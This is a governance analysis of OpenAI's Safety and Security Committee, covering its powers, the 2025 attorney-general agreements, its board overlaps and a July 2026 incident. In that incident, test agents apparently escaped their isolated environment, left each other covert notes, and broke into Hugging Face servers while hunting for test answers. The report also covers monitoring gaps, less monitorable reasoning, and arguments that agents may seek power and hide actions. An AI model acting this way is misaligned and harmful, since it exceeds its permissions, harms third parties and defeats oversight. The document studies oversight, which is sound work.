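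Kolter also had an outside interest. He is a founder of Gray Swan, an AI security startup, and was its chief technical adviser when he joined the board. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (Kolter, 2025), he explained that large AI developers are the market for its tools for assessing models. Those developers might include OpenAI, in which case the committee's chair would have an interest in one of the company's suppliers. OpenAI disclosed his Gray Swan post when it appointed him. I think this conflict is milder than Altman's, because a firm that sells testing gains when developers test more. But a supplier may also hesitate to offend a large customer, and OpenAI should say how it handles the conflict.

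The committee's biggest weakness was its evidence, because company leaders gave the briefings and company staff ran most of the tests behind them. At the same event in February 2025, somebody asked Kolter how likely it was that OpenAI was running an AI agent with access to its own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Kolter replied that nobody was doing this "as far as I'm aware". This was a careful answer to a question he had not prepared for, but it also shows that a part-time chair can vouch for what happens inside the company only as far as people there have told him.

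Kolter added that he did not expect internal systems to be the main concern in the near future, and that very capable models in wide release worried him more. Many people in the field would have agreed at the time. The SSC's new power to delay releases reflected the same priority, since delaying a release does not stop a company from using the model internally.

The committee's independence apparently did not give it control of the testing schedule either. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices were still very rigorous and that such descriptions were not "very fair". If the report was right, the committee either accepted the shorter tests or could not prevent them. Better automated tests could justify some of the reduction, but OpenAI has not published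 the committee's view.

A stronger committee would not have satisfied Toner and McCauley, who wanted governments to regulate AI. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that, without external oversight, "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable". Their argument also applies to the changes made that September, because the full board could have reversed them as easily as it made them. Meanwhile, OpenAI was lobbying against a California bill that would have required safety protocols. More than 30 of its current and former employees supported the bill.

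### Staff, budget and outside advice

In 2024, OpenAI did not announce any staff or budget for the committee, or any right for it to hire its own experts. In May, OpenAI promised to consult outside specialists to support the committee's work, naming Rob Joyce and John Carlin, both former US cybersecurity officials. But OpenAI itself was to retain them, and Joyce was already advising the company on security. The September announcement does not mention either man. The committee's internal charter may give it resources or rights that OpenAI did not announce.

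By contrast, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee that oversees a listed American company's accounts hires the outside auditors, who report directly to it. The committee may engage its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense, and employees must have a confidential way to send it complaints about accounting. Congress passed the act after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, where directors had relied on figures that management supplied. OpenAI was a private company in 2024 and the act does not deal with AI safety, but a company can give part-time directors similar powers if it wants them to find things out for themselves.

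The SSC would probably have benefited more from having its own staff than from stronger wording about delays. Two or three engineers who reported to Kolter could have rerun a test or read the raw results before a briefing. In 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that Kolter was a good choice and that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it "is actually able to hire staff and play a robust role".

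According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began a pilot in November 2026 in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. If the assessors can take their findings straight to the committee, its members can compare them with management's briefings.

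## The conditions two attorneys general set in 2025

Until October 2025, OpenAI's directors could have taken away the Safety and Security Committee's (SSC) power to delay a release as easily as they had granted it. But to complete its recapitalisation that month, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and it promised them that the SSC would stay with the nonprofit and could halt the release of a model. California can take OpenAI to court if the company breaks that promise. The agreements do little, however, to help officials find out whether the SSC uses its power, and even less to help the public find out.

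### Why two state officials had a say

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, whose duties include supervising charities. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and that state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents its intended beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity" according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in his state, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

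OpenAI's original plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with charitable projects in health care, education and science while a separate company ran the AI business. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) points out that the nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder. A safety committee on its board would therefore have had no authority over the business. OpenAI gave up that plan in May 2025, after what Jennings's office calls "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. When the deal closed, Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that OpenAI had made several changes because of its talks with them and was better for those changes.

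Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025. The next day, Jennings issued a statement of no objection that listed the commitments it was conditional on.

### What OpenAI promised

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the committee | It belongs to the nonprofit Foundation, not to the company | Both attorneys general |
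| Power over releases | It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow the release | Both attorneys general |
| Approval right | A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions | The Foundation, as a party to the contract; California, which receives a copy |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission | Both attorneys general; the Foundation, which can remove directors |
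| Committee chair | Sits on the Foundation's board only, but may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees | Both attorneys general |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, counting the chair, have no seat on the company's board | Both attorneys general |
| Notice | OpenAI warns California before material changes to the committee's authority, and Delaware before significant changes in governance | The official who should have had the warning |

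The power to halt a release goes further than anything OpenAI had announced before. In 2024 it said that the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee itself can require extra safeguards or stop a release. It can do this even when a model has passed every test in the Preparedness Framework, which covers only a few severe risks. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee considers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including what chatbots do to people's mental health. In principle, it could have stopped an update like the flattering one of April 2025, which the Safety Advisory Group probably had no reason to examine.

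According to the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority, and Kolter also regarded the agreements as largely confirming authority it already had. If so, the committee had for a year held a stronger power than OpenAI had publicly described.

The committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's directors signed on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the independent committee. The memorandum quotes one phrase from the resolution, and in November 2025 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the full text and any other document that defines the committee's job. The approval right is just as unclear, because it has to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" and outsiders don't know what that practice was. If management used to bring the committee finished decisions to sign, it could keep doing so under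 this condition.

The memorandum expressly lets the committee halt only releases, and it is also unclear whether the committee can stop anything else. Its oversight extends to "model development", and the approval right covers the company's safety and security actions in general, so a determined chair could argue that he may stop a training run or an internal deployment. The lack of an express power to do so looks like a serious omission now, since the worst incident of 2026 happened during testing.

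### Deciding on the mission alone

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its mission against shareholders' interests. But on safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company had to write this rule into its certificate of incorporation. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain called it the most important of the concessions.

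The rule covers everything that SSC members decide in that role, so any question the committee takes up counts as a safety question. It also seems to bar them from considering the Foundation's own financial interest. The Foundation held shares worth about $130 billion at the closing, along with a warrant that entitles it to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain fears that the warrant could make the committee favour speed. A member who voted for a release to benefit the Foundation financially would be breaking the rule, even if the Foundation meant to spend the money on curing diseases.

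The rule is hard to enforce because it restricts directors' reasons without forbidding any particular decision. A director who wants to launch can argue that the model will help millions of patients, or that a less careful rival will take the lead if OpenAI waits. Both arguments concern the mission, so proving that money was the real motive would require emails or testimony, and the director may sincerely believe the argument about patients. The rule also leaves out some decisions that affect safety indirectly. Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not expressly covering lobbying.

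### What the committee can find out

Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same safety information as its directors, so he can hear about a product while it is still being planned. However, he learns only what management tells the directors. At a board meeting in the winter of 2022, OpenAI's leaders did not tell the directors about the test in India, so an observer with Kolter's rights would not have learned about it there either.

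The committee may benefit more from another clause, which requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to models, research and employees. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this access to check management's test results itself.

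The memorandum leaves it up to the Foundation whether to staff and resource the committee properly. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published a year after the deal, wrongly says that the memorandum requires this. *Not For Private Gain* more accurately treated resources as something to watch for. It argued that part-time directors could not realistically oversee a company of thousands without full-time staff and outside experts. Employees borrowed from the company would solve only part of the problem at best, since they would be checking the work of colleagues and managers they will return to.

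### Enforcing the terms

California's agreement is a signed contract. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. It sets no fines, so the state would have to ask the court for a remedy. In Delaware, Jennings can rely on her conditions and her general power over the state's nonprofits. She told the Financial Times that October that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

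Both officials can also act if the nonprofit's directors neglect their legal duties. Not For Private Gain argues that, in principle, this would include the committee releasing a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Such a case would be hard to win because the state would have to show that the model was too dangerous to release, which experts will dispute, and probably also that the members had the wrong motive. Showing that the chair had taken a seat on the company's board would require only a list of directors. The terms about who sits on which board are therefore easier to enforce than those about how the committee must use its power.

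An attorney general also has to learn of a breach before acting on it. OpenAI must give advance notice if it changes the SSC's authority, but no clause expressly requires it to report a release that the SSC did not approve or tried to stop. Bonta's office can meet senior company staff every quarter and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, but the memorandum provides for no meetings with the SSC. The state can charge OpenAI for outside experts only when they review transactions that need 21 days' notice, such as a change of control or a move out of California, so the state would have to pay for a second opinion on whether a model was safe.

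The notice gives officials time to object or go to court, but not a veto. Employees and users have less recourse because the memorandum applies only to its two parties. Someone who discovered a bypass could complain to Bonta but presumably could not sue under the memorandum.

California's actions in 2026 give some idea of how enforcement works. Bonta opened a formal investigation after the July security incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

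Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the suit relies on a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The state says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

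These are one side's allegations, but if they are even roughly right, neither the regular meetings nor subpoenas got Bonta the information he wanted. He could have brought a case about business practices even without the memorandum. The promises about the committee probably give him some extra leverage, but no court appears to have ruled on what they mean.

### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors matters less when most of them are also Foundation directors. At the closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors were to sit on both boards. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY, to both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointments as preparation for a stock market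 listing, possibly in 2027. On 9 September, Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board, bringing it to eleven directors.

| | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 |

OpenAI met the 28 October 2026 deadline for a second separate director seven weeks early by recruiting somebody new, the option that changed least. Under the memorandum, "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair was to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had told the public that a second director would "transition" to that position, which sounds as if one of the seven shared directors would give up a seat at the company. The number of shared directors is now higher than when OpenAI made that promise. Delaware's wording requires only two separate directors, and even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts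 that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, although it calls this the bare minimum. Neither agreement sets a later deadline for more separation.

OpenAI says sharing directors keeps the mission and commercial success together and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who know the company's plans are harder to mislead, and a Foundation board with no shared directors might have to rely on whatever briefings the company chose to give. The mission-only rule also removes part of the conflict, because a director's duty on safety is the same on both boards.

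Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked Altman's dismissal in 2023, which was an attempt to do so, but it lasted only five days and hardly refutes him. If the company ignored the committee today, the Foundation's final remedy would be to replace the company's directors. To do that, Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four of the nine current directors.

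The same arithmetic gives the two of them only limited protection. Investors can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain. Investors can't vote directors off the Foundation's board, but the Foundation's other directors, including Altman, choose who serves on the committee.

Some members also have a private financial interest in OpenAI's growth. The *OpenAI Report Card*, citing documents from the Musk trial, lists committee member Adam D'Angelo, along with Altman and Brockman, as an owner of shares in the chip company Cerebras. Cerebras signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. It benefits if OpenAI keeps growing, regardless of which model OpenAI launches in a given month, so the shares give D'Angelo little incentive to approve a particular release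 too readily, but he still has good reason to explain how he handles the conflict.

The memorandum's remedy for divided loyalties is annual training. The company's own chief compliance officer provides it, together with outside lawyers.

### Why Christiano joined

The committee now seems to have five members. Kolter chairs it, and Christiano has joined. Fortune (2024) listed D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as members when the committee became independent, and no one has announced that any of them has left. Two of the five therefore have no seat on the company's board, compared with one of four before Christiano joined.

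In explaining why he joined, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He argued that AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself. Each improvement would then produce more and better artificial researchers, and progress could become extremely fast. He also argued that developers train AI agents by rewarding them for results, which could lead the agents to seek power, resist human control and hide what they have done if that earns more reward. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical.

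He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He wanted developers to share evidence about risks and safeguards, slow down where necessary and work towards common standards.

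Until then the committee had depended heavily on Kolter to question technical briefings, so a second expert should make the committee harder to mislead. Christiano also has leverage that doesn't come from any agreement, because he has said publicly that OpenAI is not doing enough, and its leaders know that his resignation in protest would embarrass the company badly. But he can resign only once, so the threat is useful only over something very serious.

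He also remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the conflict of interest, but it also keeps one of the government's best-known experts out of its model testing.

Christiano's own standard is behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and by that standard his appointment is not evidence that OpenAI's models are safe. The committee's decisions would be better evidence if outsiders could see them.

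### How to read a record without refusals

Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. By September 2026 he had not commented publicly on that year's security incidents either, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The article describes the committee as having the final decision on releases such as Astra. It adds that OpenAI did not answer a question about Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety.

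The number of refusals may be zero. If it is, Aghion and Tirole's warning about counting refusals applies. Suppose a company plans twenty releases, and five of the plans have a serious safety flaw. If the managers fear the committee, they repair all five before submitting them, and the committee approves twenty sound releases. If the committee is a rubber stamp, the managers repair nothing, and it approves fifteen sound releases and five dangerous ones. Neither committee has refused anything. A third committee, as strict as the first but harder to predict, might refuse two plans whose flaws the managers had missed, and so look tougher than the first without making the public any safer.

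A record without refusals becomes more suspicious as it gets longer, because even careful managers sometimes misjudge what a strict committee will accept. If they correctly anticipate its objections to a flawed plan nine times in ten, the chance of no refusals is 59% over five flawed plans (0.9⁵) and 12% over twenty (0.9²⁰). With a rubber-stamp committee, it is always 100%. Someone who began by thinking the two kinds of committee equally likely should put the chance of a strict one at 37% after five flawed plans without a refusal (0.59 ÷ 1.59), and at 11% after twenty. Outsiders don't know how many of OpenAI's plans were flawed, so they can't tell which of these figures is closer to the right one.

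Public delays are weak evidence of whether the committee has real authority. When OpenAI held back a model in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Management may have acted on its own, because it expected the committee to object, or because the committee had already objected.

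Kolter attributed his silence to the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings. If members keep that rule whatever the answer is, his silence is not evidence of a good or bad record. OpenAI could also have a legal reason to keep quiet about refusals, since a plaintiff might use one to show that the company had known a product was dangerous.

The best way to tell a feared committee from a passive one would be for an independent reviewer to take a sample of the releases it approved, read the evidence available at the time, and judge whether each should have gone ahead. Nearly all of a feared committee's approvals would be justified, while a passive one's would include some that no careful reviewer would have passed.

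Dated drafts would help explain why the approvals stood. If an early launch plan lacked a safeguard and a later one included it because a manager expected the committee to insist, the committee had influenced the release without refusing anything. It probably had no influence if the plans never changed, or changed only because customers complained. Not For Private Gain expressed hope that the attorneys general would require the committee to document its important decisions as it makes them. Such records are much more reliable than recollections, as Jason Kwon's Slack message about GPT-4 Turbo showed.

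OpenAI could publish some of this without revealing how to misuse a model. It could list the releases that the committee reviewed, and outsiders could compare that list with the products that came out to see whether any had skipped review. It could publish figures on delays and changes six months later, so that rivals learned nothing about current plans. The company must already report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and these figures would fit on a page of that report.

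## The July 2026 security incident and the delayed launches

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The model that carried out most of the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the Safety and Security Committee's (SSC) power to halt releases did not apply.

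### From the first warning to the break-in

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began during training in May, when agents that were supposed to work alone learned to leave each other notes on an internal service that supplied software packages. By 26 May, some had also used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both around then, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the notes.

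OpenAI's technical report describes two later occasions when staff could have stopped the tests or kept them stopped. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the cyberattack test and found the agents' message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents overloaded the package service and it failed. Staff took it offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and let the tests resume on 7 July, but the agents regained internet access a day later.

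The agents were looking for the answers to their test and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 10 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

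The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they got it. The test was partly to blame because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

Hugging Face found the intrusion first, contained it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff did not connect the break-in with their own agents until 20 July, the day after an alert. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July and credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That fairly describes the 19 July alert, but Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier.

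OpenAI's statements about which models took part also need careful reading. It said on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release had helped exploit Hugging Face, and repeated in August that Astra, its next flagship, was not involved. Both statements appear to be true, but the technical report adds that on 19 July a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package service.

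### Who had to approve the test

No published rule seems to have required that any of the three review bodies approve it. The published rules for the deployment safety board and the SSC expressly cover only releases and deployment, so such a requirement could only come from the Preparedness Framework, which covers the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability, but requires them during development only if the model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test, as High for cyber risk. The company does not appear to have published a rating for the prototype, which it described as even more capable. If the prototype was also High, the framework did not require anyone to approve the safeguards for laboratory testing.

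The framework applies to important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, so the SAG could arguably review internal deployments. But a test of a model's abilities is not clearly a deployment, and it had been similarly unclear whether Microsoft's trial in India was one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in force since May, was no stricter. Under it, risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development. It also lists "evading the controls of a model developer" as a form of loss of control. OpenAI had therefore described this kind of event two months before it happened, but had not required a review of the tests that could cause it.

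A trigger based on capability works badly for such tests, because OpenAI runs them to find out how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs. The model therefore takes the riskiest test before anyone has established how dangerous it is. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can count as Critical if it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. The technical report's conclusion that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments" comes close to that threshold. The comparison is imperfect because many agents had pooled their work, while the threshold concerns what a model can do. But if the prototype was near the Critical level, OpenAI learned this from the break-in.

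OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards, because a filter that blocks cyberattacks would hide the ability it wanted to measure. That reason does not justify the lack of monitoring. OpenAI already had systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on this test. It later calculated that the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

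A review beforehand might have caught the gap in monitoring, because a reviewer needed only to ask which work the monitors covered. The flaws that let the agents escape the isolated environment were harder to spot. Nobody knew about them, and OpenAI had tested the environment, so reviewers would probably have accepted it.

OpenAI had recently seen another case of pre-deployment tests missing problems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which it published the day before disclosing the incident, describes limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods. Staff ran into failures that earlier evaluations had not found. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can predict everything a model will do.

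### The review bodies before and after

OpenAI has not reported that the SAG or the SSC considered the test in advance, or that either heard about the message board in May, the alert of 27 June or the decision to resume on 7 July. Its published account first mentions the SSC on 21 July, when OpenAI said its review of the incident was proceeding "with oversight from" the committee. It was also briefing the committee regularly on new security controls and their impact. A week later, OpenAI promised to go over the completed review with both bodies.

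Briefing a committee doesn't show that it decided anything. According to OpenAI's technical report, the teams handling the response reported regularly to executive leadership. The company's long public account of 26 August mentions neither the SAG nor the SSC.

It would be unreasonable to expect part-time directors to have stopped the break-in, which went from stolen credentials to control of several systems in about three days. But when the decision of 7 July was made, staff had just found that agents had taken over an internal service, and no known deadline prevented them from waiting a few days for a second opinion. A rule that a body outside the research team must approve a restart after a security incident would have been a small burden. It might not have worked, because responders did not yet appreciate what the message board meant, but it would have given somebody a reason to ask about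 it.

In August, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run, and who can approve restarting it. It did not name the people or bodies who would hold those powers.

### Who ordered the delays

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed launches and reworked its processes. The delays that summer and autumn did not all have the same cause.

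After the incident, OpenAI halted some research and restored it in stages. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the prototype. It then paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

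Astra's delay had a separate cause, the finding in early August that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI did not give the original launch date in either of its August posts, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

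It is also unclear from the posts who made these decisions. They use "we" throughout and mention neither the SAG nor the SSC. Under the framework, the SAG should have judged whether Astra had crossed the threshold, and it may well have. The SSC may have pressed for the pauses in private. On the public evidence, though, management chose the delays, or at least announced them as its own.

Altman described them in much the same way at the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," he said, and he promised that OpenAI would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). By "unilaterally" he presumably meant without waiting for competitors, but he still presented slowing down as the company's choice.

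This is better evidence for the framework's authority than for the committee's. OpenAI apparently restricted work on its most important product because of a written threshold it had adopted long before any of its models came near it. But a committee's power is clearest when management wants to go ahead and cannot, and in the summer of 2026 management had many reasons of its own to wait: agents had broken into OpenAI's research systems, another company had been harmed, and OpenAI could not yet be sure of containing the next model.

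### The controls of November 2026

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. It defines "internal deployment" narrowly, as staff doing real work with a model outside its isolated environment. The July test belonged to the earlier research stage under that definition. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarizes the document in detail.

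| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | What comes before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of its behaviour and of how easily monitors can detect unsafe actions; a safety review |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages on Slack, source code and company infrastructure | Training for safe behaviour, filters and monitoring | More safety tests, a study of alerts from internal use, outside testing of the most capable models; a safety review |
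| External deployment | Users' own tasks and systems | Training for safe behaviour, filters and later investigation of misuse | No further stage |

A review can therefore stop a model either before staff start using it for ordinary work or before the public gets it. The earlier check improves on a rule that covers only releases. OpenAI calls the move to internal deployment a big change in risk, because the model can then affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

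It is less clear who can refuse approval at these two points. According to 日本時事新聞, the SAG "may" check decisions at each stage, and the SSC oversees them. The safety review is compulsory, but the SAG's involvement is apparently optional, and OpenAI's leadership can still reject its advice. The SAG clearly has the final say only on whether to disclose safety incidents. Any employee can propose disclosure, and the SAG decides if people disagree, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) also reports. This power is useful because outsiders learn about most incidents only if the company tells them, but it does not allow the SAG to stop a model.

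Neither review point would have caught the July prototype, because OpenAI never planned to move it beyond research. At that stage the company relies on technical safeguards. It has teams of its own models try to break out of the isolated environments, and monitors everything its frontier models do there. If a model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A central control can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and output stops by default if the control fails.

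These measures suit the problem better than a committee meeting would, but someone has to decide that they are good enough before a training run begins. The November arrangements include no pre-research review that a model could fail. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, suggests one. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on the rules and called safety cases an "aspirational north star". Giving the SAG or the SSC the right to reject this documentation would close the gap that the July incident exposed.

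### Whether the response came too late

Several facts count in OpenAI's favour. It disclosed its role a day after making the connection, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, publish their own investigation. It also called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted expensive delays. In October, however, it dismissed safety researchers who had worked on the investigation. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both reported in the weeks after the incident that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

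The company's best evidence is its response to a later incident on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a configuration error and put questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. In the summer, about eight weeks had passed between the first sighting of unauthorised internet access and a full response.

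Even so, staff took two and a half hours to stop the agent's work in September. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, responders to the most serious alerts should pause the activity if they cannot confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. Either this alert fell into a lower category or the responders took five times as long as they should have. The 35-second switch does not solve this, because the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, but the automatic pause does if the monitors detect the problem.

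Critics have the stronger case about the months before July. OpenAI's staff saw the message board and the internet access in May, saw the board again in June, and restarted the tests in July. The company concedes that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. A disputed report that it disbanded its Preparedness team in July would make matters worse if true. Researchers told NPR that the outside checks that followed are narrower than Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

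Hindsight makes the May warning look clearer than it was. Agents often cheat on tests, and a note asking for a missing file must have seemed merely odd. The response to the 27 June alert is harder to excuse, because by then responders knew that agents in a cyberattack test were communicating through a channel nobody had given them. They knew this two weeks before the break-in, but no rule required them to report it to anyone whose job was to order a stop.

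## The October 2026 dismissals and the letter to the committee

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026, accusing them of a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. On 8 October, the researchers denied wrongdoing in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the little-known Mission Advisory Council. They warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The SSC gets most of its information from management, so it depends on employees to tell it what management leaves out.

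All three had worked on subjects that the committee oversees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. He had also studied why OpenAI's Astra-class models had become less monitorable, meaning their written reasoning revealed less about what they were doing. Balesni took part in the same investigation and was working on commitments between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. Wang co-led the programme on safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that OpenAI had proposed on 28 September, days before she was dismissed.

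### The two accounts

The Wall Street Journal was first to report the dismissals, on 1 October. It said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that OpenAI said that day that they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information. On 9 October, the day after the letter, the company added that it had acted on the findings of an investigation. OpenAI gave no more specific explanation, according to an Associated Press report published as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

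| Point | OpenAI | The researchers | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests | Why OpenAI chose dismissal over a milder penalty |
| The rules | They violated "clear policies" | Policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time" | What the written rules were at the time |
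| Korbak | No details | OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was his job | Which messages, and what they contained |
| Balesni | No details | He removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders, and checked with his managers | Whether anyone approved the particular material |
| Wang | No details | She accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's account and reported it within minutes | Whether OpenAI accuses her of anything else |
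| A leak to The Information about less monitorable model designs | No details | They were not the source and do not know who was | Who leaked it |
| A board-level memo that somebody allegedly shared | No details | Nobody raised it with them, and they believe the allegation is mistaken | Whether anyone shared it, and with whom |

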